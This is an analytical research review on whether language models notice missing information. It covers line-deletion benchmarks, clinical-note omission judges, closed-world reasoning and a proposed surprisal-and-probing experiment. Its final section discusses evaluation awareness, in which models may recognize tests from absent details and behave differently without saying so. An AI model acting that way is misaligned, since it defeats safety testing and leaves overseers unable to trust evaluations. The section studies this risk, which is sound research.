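
| | Average | Numbers | Poems | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with written reasoning | 71.2% | 95.4% | 87.3% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 69.6% | 96.0% | 72.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 91.4% | 73.5% | 35.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 57.5% | 54.3% | 36.2% |
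| DeepSeek-R1, with written reasoning | 30.4% | 29.5% | 38.7% | 23.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.7% | 21.9% | 4.9% | 17.3% |

On the poems, Mixtral scored lower than it would have by copying out the original. Yet it scored perfectly on a test of finding one out-of-place piece of information in text of the same length. Written reasoning raised Gemini's and Claude's average scores by about 5 points and used around 8,000 extra tokens per item. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models were writing the document out again.

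The researchers also tested three of the models on insertions. They added lines about Harry Potter characters to the poems and code changes, at the same rate as the deletions, and asked which lines were extra. All three scored about 99.5% on the poems and between 86% and 97% on the code changes. Their scores for deletions were 56.9 points lower on average.

This comparison exaggerates the difference between insertions and deletions. The prompt told the models that the extra lines concerned Harry Potter, so the models could find those lines without looking at the original. A fairer test would use the same two texts for both tasks. If the researcher presents the shortened poem as the original and the full poem as the recitation, the deleted lines become insertions and the correct answer stays the same.

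Fu and colleagues also varied the proportion of missing lines between zero and a half, and found that models scored lower when fewer lines were missing. They suggest that deleting more lines creates longer unbroken runs of missing text, which a model can copy without having to stop and start. But the scoring alone would produce some of this pattern. Suppose a model always names 80% of the missing lines and wrongly names 5% of the others. In a 100-line poem, it will score 71% if 10 lines are missing and 85% if 40 are missing, although it is equally good at telling missing lines from the rest. Researchers could avoid this problem by reporting the two rates separately.

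### Whether attention has nothing to find at a gap

Fu and colleagues attribute the low scores to the fact that attention has no key to match at a gap. Putting a visible marker in each gap raised scores by about 16 points, a relative increase of 35.7%, across two kinds of marker and three models. The words "missing line" in angle brackets helped more than a row of underscores.

On the poems and code changes, the better marker raised scores by about 21 points on average, a little over a third of the 56.9-point difference between deletions and insertions. Besides supplying a key, the markers reveal how many lines are missing and where, so a model only has to find the line before each marker in the original and copy the next line. The improvement fits the attention explanation, but it would also occur if models had trouble finding where lines were missing.

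Putting the same marker between every two lines, whether or not anything is missing there, would separate these possibilities. Each gap would then have a key, but the markers would not show where something is missing. If scores still rose, the lack of a key would be a good explanation. If they didn't, the original markers probably helped by showing where the omissions were.

Reversing the order of the documents would be another test of the attention explanation. Fu and colleagues always put the original first, and since a transformer draws only on earlier words, it processes a deleted line before it has any information about the copy. If the shortened copy came first, the model could look there for each line of the original as it reads. But attention weights normally add up to one, so when no line matches, the model still receives a mixture of information from other places, which it would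 have to learn to recognize as a sign that nothing matched.

Claude scored 91.4% on number sequences without written reasoning, even though a missing number leaves no key for attention to match. This counts against any claim that attention makes the task impossible. Some of the sequences go up or down in equal steps, so a jump from 117 to 125 reveals the omission, while others are in random order. Separate scores for the random sequences would show how well models find missing numbers without a pattern to help them.

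### Higher scores in 2026

The top four entries on the AbsenceBench website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, are still these results from 2025. *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Martins Bianco and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores, from a study of whether a coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs, could rebuild a published benchmark from a description of it. One program was based on the AbsenceBench paper and another on a structured summary. According to the paper, both programs asked a Claude model which lines were missing, as in the original test, so the high scores do not come from a program that compares the two documents itself.

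| | Program based on the paper | Program based on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Code changes | 44.7% | 23.4% |
| Everything pooled, first full run | 71.3% | 58.6% |
| Everything pooled, final run | 96.1% | 91.6% |

After failures on long prompts in the first run, Benjelloun and colleagues split the work into chunks of 80 rows and checked that no rows were missing or out of order. Much of the improvement therefore seems to have come from this procedure. A low score on a long list of deletions may partly reflect trouble handling the list.

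The code changes show another reason for low scores, which is that the model also listed many lines that were not missing. With the program based on the paper, it named 99.9% of the missing lines, but only 28.8% of the lines it named were missing. It listed about 13 lines per item when fewer than 4 were missing. With the other program, which used a more general prompt that did not direct it to the changed lines, it listed about 26. The model nearly always included the missing lines with both programs, so its low scores do not mean that it overlooked them.

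Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program could solve every item. A coding agent could write one and get a perfect score without having any record of a particular missing line, because the program would do the comparison. The agent would only need to know that the two documents can be compared. Once the program printed the missing lines, the agent could read them like any other text. A model that copies out the original document in its reasoning gets similar help.

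Even without such help, the test differs from the infant experiments. An infant has to remember the toy, whereas AbsenceBench gives the model the equivalent of a photograph of the stage taken before the toy disappeared. A high score therefore shows that a model can compare two records on request, but not that it expects anything that isn't in the text it was given.

### Clinical notes with a fact left out

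The task is harder when the model has no complete copy to compare. Some doctors use AI systems that draft a clinical note from the conversation with a patient, and a second model, called a judge, may then check the note against the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges detect omissions. The judge has the transcript but cannot match it to the note line by line, because the note rewords and condenses the conversation. Much of what people say in a consultation doesn't belong in the note, so the judge also has to identify the details that do, such as an allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

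The researchers made 500 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was clean, and the other was the same except for a single error. They removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered one in the other 202. They tried eight kinds of judge, varying whether they told the judge to check only accuracy or also completeness, whether it gave a verdict or a score out of ten, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

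A judge's score is how often it rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counted as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when something had been added or altered, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when something had been removed. Half of the judges were told to check only accuracy, and a note can be accurate and still leave something out. The other four were also told to check completeness, which makes them the fairer test, and they scored between 0.54 and 0.63 on omissions.

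A judge in a clinic has no clean version of a note to compare it with. When the best of the eight judges was given one note at a time, it flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two others flagged over 40% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones.

The best judge also scored higher when Fox and colleagues had removed every trace of a fact (0.69) than when the note still stated it under another heading (0.53). A judge that raises no objection in the second case is not clearly wrong, because the note still contains the information.

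Changing the wording, asking several times and having an optimization program rewrite the prompt did not produce a usable judge. It helped to list the facts in the transcript first, then check whether the note contained each one. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. Using separate steps, in which the model that listed the facts never saw the note, they detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the clean ones. Using a single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure, they detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

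This is better evidence that models need something definite to look for than the markers in AbsenceBench are, because a list of expected facts does not reveal which one is missing. In the terms of the infant experiments, the list supplies the expectation. The judges may have missed the allergy because they never expected the note to mention it, so its absence did not conflict with any expectation. A list can also include too many facts. One procedure checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the clean notes, since no normal note includes that much.

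The amount of reasoning changed along with the list, however. The eight original judges could not reason in writing before they answered, and the single prompt worked only when the model could. On one set of notes, the prompt's score rose from 0.55 to 0.67 when the model could reason more. A judge from another model family, which could not run without some reasoning, also detected about 20% of omissions with few false alarms. The weakness may therefore be smaller in models that reason at length by default. Fox and colleagues also run a judge of this kind commercially. The physician who sided with their method on ten disputed notes is one of them, but did not know which judge gave which verdict.

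### When a failed search is evidence

Both kinds of test treat a failed search as evidence of absence. For example, a judge that does not find the allergy in the note marks it as omitted. This inference is more reasonable when the search would have been more likely to find the missing item if it had been there.

Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a toy is in a room, and let *d* be the probability that a search finds the toy if it is there. A search of a room without the toy always fails. After a failed search, the probability that the toy is absent is

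$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{not found}) = \frac{1 - p}{(1 - p) + p(1 - d)}$$

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the toy is in the room. If a glance through the door would reveal it 20% of the time, not seeing it raises the probability that it is absent from 50% to 56%. If a thorough search would find it 90% of the time, not finding it raises the probability to 91%. If the search could never have found the toy (*d* = 0), not finding it is no evidence that it is absent.

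The same formula separates surprise from belief in an absence. The probability of a failed search is 1 − *pd*, which gives its surprisal:

| Toy in the room before the search (*p*) | Search would find it (*d*) | Toy absent after a failed search | Surprisal of the failed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 56% | 0.2 bits |
| 50% | 90% | 91% | 0.9 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 90% | 100% | 100% | 3.3 bits |

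Someone who strongly expected to find the toy will be more surprised not to find it, but will also have more reason to suspect that the search missed it. In the third row, the failed search is much more surprising than in the second, yet the absence is much less certain. A large response to a missing object therefore does not show that the observer has concluded it is gone. The response and the conclusion go together only when the search would almost certainly find the object if it were there, as when an infant looks at a small, well-lit stage.

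Writers usually leave most things out, so if a story doesn't mention a toy, that is very weak evidence that there is no toy in the room. A complete inventory of the room that didn't list a toy would be strong evidence.

### Complete and incomplete lists

*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make this distinction. Its benchmark, CROWN-QA, has 2,500 pairs of questions about invented records. Each pair repeats the same question and the same facts, none of which mentions the thing asked about, and changes only the description of the source. In one pair, the question is whether a conference published a paper with a certain phrase in its title, and the facts are three titles without the phrase. The answer is no if the titles come from the conference's "master index", but unknown if they come from a "highlights digest".

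In half the pairs, the second source is incomplete, like the digest. In the other half, it is complete but too narrow, like a full index of the main program when the question is about the whole conference. Min and colleagues call it over-closure when a model answers "no" although the source does not justify it, and under-closure when a model answers "unknown" although the source is complete and covers the question. A pair counts as correct only if both answers are right, so a model cannot score by always answering "no" or "unknown".

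| | Over-closure | Under-closure | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, no rule given | 37.2% | 21.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, rule and written reasoning | 27.9% | 4.4% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no rule given | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, rule and written reasoning | 12.4% | 7.8% | 79.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B, no rule given | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B, rule and written reasoning | 24.8% | 4.9% | 70.9% |

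Without an explanation of the rule, all three models were more prone to over-closure than to under-closure. Over-closure can be reasonable. By Bayes' rule, a thing's absence from even an incomplete list makes it somewhat less likely to exist, and a model that answers "no" may mean "probably not". But the errors continued after the prompt stated that "no" requires complete evidence. Telling the models to answer "unknown" when in doubt mostly replaced one error with the other. For Qwen, it reduced over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%.

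The models made more errors with incomplete sources than with narrow ones, especially when only the source's name showed that it was incomplete. With the rule and written reasoning, they got at least 94.9% of the pairs right when the text explicitly described the source's coverage. When they had to infer the coverage from names like "master index" and "highlights digest", they got between 6.4% and 15.1% right, usually because they answered "no" to both parts of a pair. When the researchers asked the models to describe what each source covered before deciding, the largest share of errors began with that description.

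These names are somewhat ambiguous, since an "activity feed" (another source treated as incomplete) might record every activity. Min and colleagues assigned the correct answers by rule and inspected a sample by hand. Answers from human readers would show how many of the models' errors are clear mistakes.

The weakness also appears with real documents. Min and colleagues tested models on titles in published conference proceedings and on drug labels, but only the proceedings allowed them to compare an incomplete selection with a complete list. With the rule and written reasoning, Haiku correctly answered "unknown" for 98.1% of the narrow lists but for only 27.8% of the incomplete ones. All three models are fairly small, so the sizes of these errors are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

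Over-closure matters for any test that asks a model whether something is there. A model that answers "no" may have a record that the toy is absent, or it may answer "no" only because it found no record of the toy. A neutral history would separate the same two states in the chicks. A direct question should therefore allow the answer "the story doesn't say".

### Failing to report and failing to represent

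A model may also detect something and not mention it. For *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) wrote 64 radiology reports that each described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. Four models mentioned the second finding almost every time when asked for all significant findings, but GPT-4o mentioned it in 8% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53% when asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule.

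These findings were present in the text, so the experiment does not test absences directly, but a model given a narrow instruction could also fail to report a missing fact. Shin counted an omission only if the same model reported the finding under the open instruction, which rules out findings the model could not report. This control does not show what the model represented under the narrow instruction, since the open instruction may have prompted it to look for the finding.

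The company's own clinical judge was originally instructed that omissions are not errors. Deleting this instruction did not help, and the judge then flagged 13.1% of the notes with omissions. Replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised this to 25.6% without changing the false alarm rate. The judge had therefore failed to report some omissions because of its instructions, not because it was unable to find them. But the new instruction may have made it search harder as well as report more, and it still missed about three quarters of the omissions.

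A model may thus fail to name a missing thing for several reasons, which call for different checks:

| Reason | Check |
|---|---|
| It did not expect the thing | Supply a list of what to expect, as Fox and colleagues did |
| It expected the thing but did not compare the expectation with the document | Ask about that thing by name |
| It registered the absence, but the instructions asked for something else | Ask openly about the same document, as Shin did |
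| It named the missing thing along with many that were not missing | Report false alarms separately, as Benjelloun and colleagues did |

Only the third is purely a failure to report. In the first two, the model doesn't represent the absence, so it has nothing to report. In the fourth, it names the missing thing but doesn't distinguish it from the others.

A correct answer also doesn't show when the model detected the absence, though a small result from AbsenceBench offers some evidence. Fu and colleagues usually identified each text as the original or the recitation before showing it. When they moved this explanation to the end, Claude's score on the poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1%. If models did all the comparing when they answered, the position of the explanation should matter little, so they may do some of it while they read. However, the second version also had no label between the two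 poems, which may have made it harder to tell where one ended and the other began.

Both versions also began by telling the model to find missing lines, so neither shows whether a model represents missing lines unprompted. To test this, a researcher could give a model the same two poems with an unrelated task, such as naming the meter, and probe its activations for the deleted lines, as Tang and colleagues did for objects removed from boxes. The probe would have to distinguish deleted lines from lines still in the copy, since the original contains both.

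## A test design that meets the known objections

No published study appears to have run the crossed design on a language model with stories about a missing object. The closest is *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, which used short stories about people moving small objects between containers. In one, Emma puts a wallet into a bag and then moves it to a box. A model passes if it assigns a higher probability to a sentence in which she later picks up the wallet from the box than to one in which she picks it up from the bag. The second sentence resembles an unexpected appearance. But a model could pass because it represents the wallet as being in the box, without representing its absence from the bag. Also, nobody in these stories opens an empty container.

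The following test is therefore a proposal, built from parts of published studies.

### Four versions of a story

Every story begins "Dora had a drawer and a basket, each with room for only one thing." The second sentence has four versions:

| History | Second sentence |
|---|---|
| Key stays | Dora put the key in the drawer and took the coin out of the basket. |
| Key leaves | Dora took the key out of the drawer and put the coin in the basket. |
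| Key only mentioned | Dora talked about the key, dusted the drawer and took the coin out of the basket. |
| Key never mentioned | Dora talked about the lamp, dusted the drawer and took the coin out of the basket. |

The next sentence is "After lunch, Dora opened the drawer", and the story ends with either "The drawer was empty" or "The key lay in the drawer".

The first two versions contain exactly the same words, which controls for word association. The drawer's room is limited because it might otherwise hold other things once the key has gone. The never-mentioned version provides the neutral history that the chick experiments lacked. The third version names the key without giving its location, which separates the effect of naming the key from the effect of its absence, something the stories about cake decorations could not do.

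Writers' habits are harder to control. Writers seldom state the obvious, and characters in fiction often open a drawer to find something gone. Both habits make the expected endings less probable and the unexpected ones more probable. Because this works against the effect, a positive result would still be convincing, but a null result might be due to these habits. In half of the stories, Dora could be making an inventory, where people do write down the obvious.

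### The measurement, with invented numbers

The main measure is the summed surprisal of the whole closing sentence. These figures, in bits, are invented:

| History | "The drawer was empty" | "The key lay in the drawer" | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key stays | 16 | 17 | −1 |
| Key leaves | 12 | 23 | −11 |
| Key only mentioned | 13 | 21 | −8 |
| Key never mentioned | 13 | 28 | −15 |

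The last column, *g*, is how much more surprising the empty drawer is than the key. Subtracting within each history removes any effect that the history has on both endings. The difference of differences is

$$D = g(\text{stays}) - g(\text{leaves}) = -1 - (-11) = 10 \text{ bits}$$

As in the infant experiments, this figure combines the response to a missing object with the response to an unexpected appearance. The third history splits it into two parts:

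$$\text{presence part} = g(\text{stays}) - g(\text{mentioned}) = -1 - (-8) = 7$$

$$\text{absence part} = g(\text{mentioned}) - g(\text{leaves}) = -8 - (-11) = 3$$

The presence part measures the effect of telling the model that the key went into the drawer, and the absence part measures the effect of telling it that the key came out. Only the absence part is evidence about whether the model represents absence. In this example, most of the 10 bits would appear even if the model treated a removed key like any key whose location is unknown.

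A researcher who used the never-mentioned version as the baseline would get an absence part of −15 − (−11) = −4, and might conclude that removing the key made it more expected in the drawer. The sign changes because naming the key lowers the surprisal of "The key lay in the drawer" by 7 bits (28 − 21). The never-mentioned version is still useful for measuring that effect.

The absence part is less tightly controlled than *D*, because the two histories it compares don't contain the same words. It also helps to know how much each ending contributes to it. In the example, removing the key makes the empty drawer 1 bit less surprising and the key 2 bits more surprising. These changes could be general effects of the history, so the researcher can add a third ending unrelated to the drawer, such as "The house was quiet", and subtract any change in its surprisal from the other two.

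The researcher should also report the surprisal of the critical words alone, which are "empty" in one ending and "key" and the final "drawer" in the other. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, found that summing over a whole sentence can hide an effect. They compared the sentence "The girl had a little beak and a bright yellow tail" after a girl had dressed up as a canary and after an unrelated sentence about a cute child. For the word "beak" alone, six models gave the higher probability after the canary costume in 90% to 99% of such items. For the whole sentence, they did so in only 76% to 84%, because the models adjusted to the odd word and then predicted the rest of the sentence more easily. The researcher should say beforehand which measure decides the result, since the two can disagree, as global and local scores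 do for video.

### Items that separate the hypotheses

A positive *D* shows that the model distinguishes stories in which the key stays in the drawer from stories in which it is removed. Either a record of what is in the drawer or a removal mark on the key could produce this result. Three further sets of stories help to separate these explanations.

**A second key elsewhere.** The key stays in the drawer throughout, and Dora either takes a different key out of the basket or puts a different key into it. Neither action should affect how surprising "The key lay in the drawer" is. But if removal marks the word "key" wherever it occurs, that sentence will be more surprising when she takes the other key out than when she puts it in. The wording should include "a different key", because Zhu and Frank's models often failed to treat a second "a dog" as a second animal.

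In the returned-key test, Dora either takes the key out of the drawer and then puts it back, or puts it in and then takes it out. The two versions use the same words in a different order. A removal mark that ignores order would appear in both, so it should produce a difference of differences of zero.

The test adds a **distractor of the same kind**, a sentence saying either that Mark did not have a key or that he did not have a coin. Neither affects the drawer, but mentioning another key may make the word "key" more probable. *When Context Misleads* found this effect in all ten models it tested. In one of its stories, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The "again" makes no sense because she had not eaten an apple before, but "apple" had a lower surprisal than in a version where the uneaten fruit was a green pear.

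The four hypotheses then predict:

| | *D* | Absence part | Different key taken from the basket | Key put back or taken out again | Extra mention of a key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracking | 0 | 0 | No effect | 0 | No effect |
| Word association only | 0 | About 0 | No effect | 0 | "Key" less surprising |
| A removal mark on the object, wherever it is | Positive | Positive, but only for the ending with the key | Key in the drawer more surprising | 0 | No effect |
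| A record of what is in each place | Positive | Positive for both endings | No effect | Positive | No effect |

The third row assumes that the model also links the key to the drawer when Dora puts it there, as Tang and colleagues' models did with objects and boxes. The fourth row assumes that the record includes empty places. A model that recorded only the things present would have a positive *D* but an absence part of about zero.

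Each of these predictions assumes that a model uses a single mechanism, but a real model may combine several, as in the Dutch results, where surprisal depended on both what Megan had eaten and the irrelevant fruit. So an effect of the extra mention would not rule out tracking. It would show how large an effect association can have, which can then be compared with the effect in the absence part. The second key is a better test than the returned key because Llama-3.1-70B handled returned objects almost perfectly but still made many mistakes with two objects of the same name.

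Association may also spread to related words. *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models* (2022) found that words related to the most likely continuation had lower surprisal than unrelated words in seven of eight models, even though neither kind was the likely word. If a model predicts "key", then "lock" may also have lower surprisal. An ending with "The lock lay in the drawer" would show how specific the expectation is. Replacing "key" with an invented word in some stories would remove any association between keys and drawers. In the study with Emma's wallet, invented words changed the models' accuracy by no more than 3 percentage points.

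### Reading the activations and changing them

The internal half of the test checks whether the model has a state that distinguishes between a key that was removed from the drawer and one the story never mentioned. Tang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each pair of object and box, so their probes cannot be applied to a new object. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used a more suitable single probe. It took an encoding of a statement, such as "the key is in the chest", along with the model's activations for the key and the chest, and classified the statement as true, false or unknown.

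On transcripts of a text game, their probe of the model T5 got every statement about an object or pair of objects right in 96.9% of cases. Always choosing the most common answer scored 81.8%, so a high overall score can hide poor performance on rare cases. For the key, the researcher should report accuracy separately for "in the drawer", "removed from the drawer", "mentioned, location unknown" and "never mentioned".

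The probe should be trained on some objects and phrasings and tested on others. If the training sentences all use "took out", a test sentence might be "Dora lent Mark the key from the drawer". The probe should also distinguish a key removed from the drawer from one removed from the basket. The same probe, trained on the words' input embeddings or on random labels as a control, should fail.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a poor score may mean that the probe has the wrong form. When Liu trained a flexible decoder directly on object locations, it was right only 51.5% of the time, far less often than the decoder that tracked people and what they held.

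To keep the probe from simply detecting the word "took", the researcher should read the activations at the end of the second sentence, not at "key", and again after "Dora opened the drawer". If the probe succeeds at the first point, that suggests the model updates its record of the drawer's contents as it reads. If it succeeds only at the second, that suggests the model works out the contents when they become relevant.

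The researcher then erases the signal that separates "removed from the drawer" from "mentioned, location unknown". The surprisals in the story where the key is removed should then match those in the story that only mentions it. With the invented figures, "The key lay in the drawer" would fall from 23 to 21 bits and "The drawer was empty" would rise from 12 to 13, so the absence part would fall from 3 to 0. The surprisal of "The coin lay in the basket" should stay the same, and erasing the same number of random directions should not produce these changes. If only the surprisal of the key ending changes, the signal probably concerns the key and not the drawer.

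An experiment by Li, Nye and Andreas gives some reason to expect success. They took one text in which somebody drained the first beaker and another in which somebody drained the second. They copied the activations for the second beaker from the second text into the first text, so that both beakers should count as empty. After this change, 75.4% of the instructions T5 produced made sense with both beakers empty, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% for the unaltered texts. This is good evidence that T5 has an internal state that influences what it does with a particular container. But they had fine-tuned T5 on texts of this kind, and a model can represent a beaker as empty without representing the absence of any particular thing.

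### Positive controls and human ratings

If *D* is zero, the researcher needs to know whether the model could have passed. One control is to ask for the location directly. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) ended stories with phrases such as "At the end of the story, the shovel was in the" and compared the probabilities of the correct location and an earlier one. They found that models generally learned to answer these questions before they learned to predict where a character with a false belief would look. It is not worth testing a model on absences if it cannot correctly complete "At the end of the story, the key was in the" after reading that Dora moved the key from the basket to the drawer.

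A second control states the drawer's contents ("Nothing was left in the drawer") just before Dora opens it, in different words from the ending. If *D* is still not positive, the cause is probably the endings or writers' habits. A very small model provides another comparison. In the study with Emma's wallet, the smallest model was right 53.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the largest in the same family reached 89.6%. If the smallest model tested here has a large *D*, the stories probably contain an unintended clue.

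People should rate how much sense each ending makes, from 1 to 5. The ratings provide a comparison and also check the stories. Ivanova and colleagues meant it to be plausible that somebody could not see a cooler inside a car, but their raters disagreed, since a cooler is large and cars have windows. Each person should read only one version of each story, mixed with other stories that have ordinary endings, so that they don't learn to expect anomalies. A separate group should write their own endings. If people rate an empty drawer as odd when the key has stayed in it, but often write that ending themselves, its low surprisal may reflect storytelling habits.

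### How many stories, and how to analyze them

Published studies differ widely in size. *When Context Misleads* used 36 sets of stories for each of its experiments with "again", and reports that similar studies have used 50 to 400 sentences. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) used 192 passages, but these were versions of only 12 scenarios.

Running the same story through a model twice gives the same surprisal, so repetition adds no information. Changing only "key" to "coin" adds little. What matters most is the number of independently written scenarios. If σ is the standard deviation of the absence part across scenarios and δ is the smallest average worth detecting, then an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level requires about

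$$n = 7.85\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

scenarios. With invented values of 6 bits for σ and 2 bits for δ, this gives 71. A reasonable plan would be 80 scenarios, with σ estimated from a pilot study first. Using five objects in each would reduce the influence of any one word. Four histories and two endings then give 80 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 3,200 stories for each model. People could rate the 640 stories with one object per scenario. Ten ratings of each would take 400 people reading 16 stories apiece.

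The analysis can start from the absence part for each scenario *f* and object *o*:

$$A_{fo} = \alpha + u_f + v_o + \varepsilon_{fo}$$

Here α is the average effect, *u*<sub>f</sub> and *v*<sub>o</sub> allow the effect to vary between scenarios and objects, and ε is the remaining variation. This is a mixed-effects model, which combines a fixed average with random variation between items. To test α, the researcher compares how well the model fits with and without it. The same analysis applies to *D* and to the separating items.

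Trott and colleagues used a similar comparison to test whether 41 language models were sensitive to what a character had seen, allowing the effect to differ between items. They corrected for the number of models with Holm's method, which sets a stricter standard for the smallest *p*-values, and found an effect in 14 models. If none of the 41 models were sensitive, about two would still pass at the 5% level by chance without a correction.

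The models need downloadable weights because the test uses both their probabilities and their activations. Versions not trained to follow instructions are probably better. In the study with Emma's wallet, that training improved answers to questions but not the word probabilities, and it lowered one small model's accuracy on the probability test from 88.5% to 78.0%.

### What each result would support

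| Result | What it would support | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails the positive controls | Nothing about absence | Whether a better model or easier stories would give a different result |
| *D* is about zero, but the model passes the controls | Its predictions do not depend on the key's history in these stories | Whether it has the information but does not use it |
| *D* is positive, but the absence part is about zero | It records that the key is in the drawer | Whether it ever records an absence |
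| The absence part is positive, but removing a different key has the same effect | It marks removed objects by name | Whether it also has a weaker record for each place |
| The absence part is positive for both endings, and the model passes the separating items | Its predictions reflect the key's absence from this drawer | Whether it recorded the absence earlier or worked it out when Dora opened the drawer |
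| The probe also succeeds on new objects and wording, and erasing its signal removes the absence part | An internal state represents the key's absence from this drawer and affects what the model predicts | Whether this happens in longer and less artificial texts |

If the probe succeeds but erasing its signal does not change the model's behavior, the information is in the activations, but the researcher has not shown that the model uses it. The model may be using another copy of the information. If instead the model passes every test of surprisal but the probe fails, that would be evidence that the model responds to the absence, but it would not show how.

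Even the result in the last row would come from stories in which somebody opens the drawer, which makes its contents relevant. A model might represent a missing key in those stories and still not represent that something is missing from a document when nobody in the document is looking for it.

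## Missing details and a model's knowledge that it is being tested

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it is running. One part of it is evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use. Developers and governments use tests to judge whether a model is safe, but if a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the results are a poor guide to its behavior in real use. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that evaluation awareness undermines conclusions drawn from such tests unless testers counteract it.

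Some tests contain an obvious sign, such as a multiple-choice question. But a test may also differ from real use by what it lacks. A simulated office may have no old messages, no other users and no untidy files, and nothing the model does there has consequences. A model that registers missing things might recognize the test from these gaps, and might do so without saying so. This argument has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven:

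1. Tests lack details that real use contains. There is good evidence for this in simulated tests, because supplying real files and tools makes them harder to recognize.
2. The model expects those details in real use. The evidence is indirect and mixed, since models sometimes mistake real sessions for tests.
3. The model registers that a particular detail is missing. This is conjecture, except where researchers have asked a model to look for signs of a test.
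4. The model treats the missing detail as a sign of a test. Models give reasons of this kind when asked, but the closest experiments found only modest effects.
5. The model need not mention it. There is good evidence that models can distinguish tests internally and say nothing, though not that they do so because of missing details.

### Asking a model whether a transcript is a test

In 2024, Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which covers seven components of situational awareness. For one of them, a model has to say whether a short text comes from a test or from deployment, meaning real use. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a larger set from 1,000 transcripts of models' exchanges with users or tools. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher score than a randomly chosen real one. An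 AUROC of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 is perfect. The best of nine models reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated this method with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A judge model reads each transcript and then answers questions about it. Of the 20 questions, 17 ask fairly directly whether the exchange was a test. The other three are indirect, such as whether anyone would suffer if the model's answer were subtly wrong. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to a test:

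$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

Here *K* is the number of questions, and *v*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the answer to question *k* suggests a test and 0 otherwise. A question that works well with one judge may work barely better than chance with another, so Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each judge.

The 12 judges had AUROCs between 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) and 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best, so later models may do better. But part of the judges' success may come from the mix of transcripts. Chats make up 76% of the test transcripts but only 56% of the real ones, so a judge that labeled every chat a test would score about 0.60.

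The answers also depend on the question. For transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 pointed to a test at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive behind the exchange, but more than 89% of the time when asked about its origin. This makes it hard to say whether GPT-5.4 "knew" that the exchanges were tests.

Li and colleagues treat how well a model recognizes tests when asked as an upper limit on what it would recognize unprompted, provided that it answers honestly. They chose AUROC partly because it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked, and a question that makes every transcript seem more like a test does not change the ranking. But the question may prompt the model to look for missing details it would otherwise ignore. The judges of clinical notes found more omissions when they first listed what to look for, and a question about testing could help in a similar way.

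### The writer's style and an infant's preference for a display

Researchers often collect real transcripts from several models. To see whether the source model matters, Li and colleagues had six models judge real coding sessions by the same six models, with about 50 transcripts for each combination of writer and judge. The average score was 0.41 for sessions by Claude Opus 4.5, 0.53 for sessions by GPT models and 0.60 for sessions by Gemini models, although the writer should have made no difference because every session was real.

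The writer's identity explained 11.25% of the variance in these scores. Judges gave nearly the same average score to their own family (0.498) as to others (0.521), so favoritism was not the main cause. The effect remained when up to nine of the last messages were replaced with new ones written by the judge. Li and colleagues traced it mainly to the models' style rather than the tasks users gave them.

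An infant's preference for a display causes the same kind of problem. In Sirois and Jackson's drawbridge experiment, infants looked longer at the full rotation regardless of what they had seen before. Similarly, judges give Gemini's sessions higher scores even when they are real. Let *e* be the effect of a transcript's coming from a test, and let *w* be the effect of its writer's style. Then

$$\text{score of tests} - \text{score of real use} = e + (w_{\text{tests}} - w_{\text{real use}})$$

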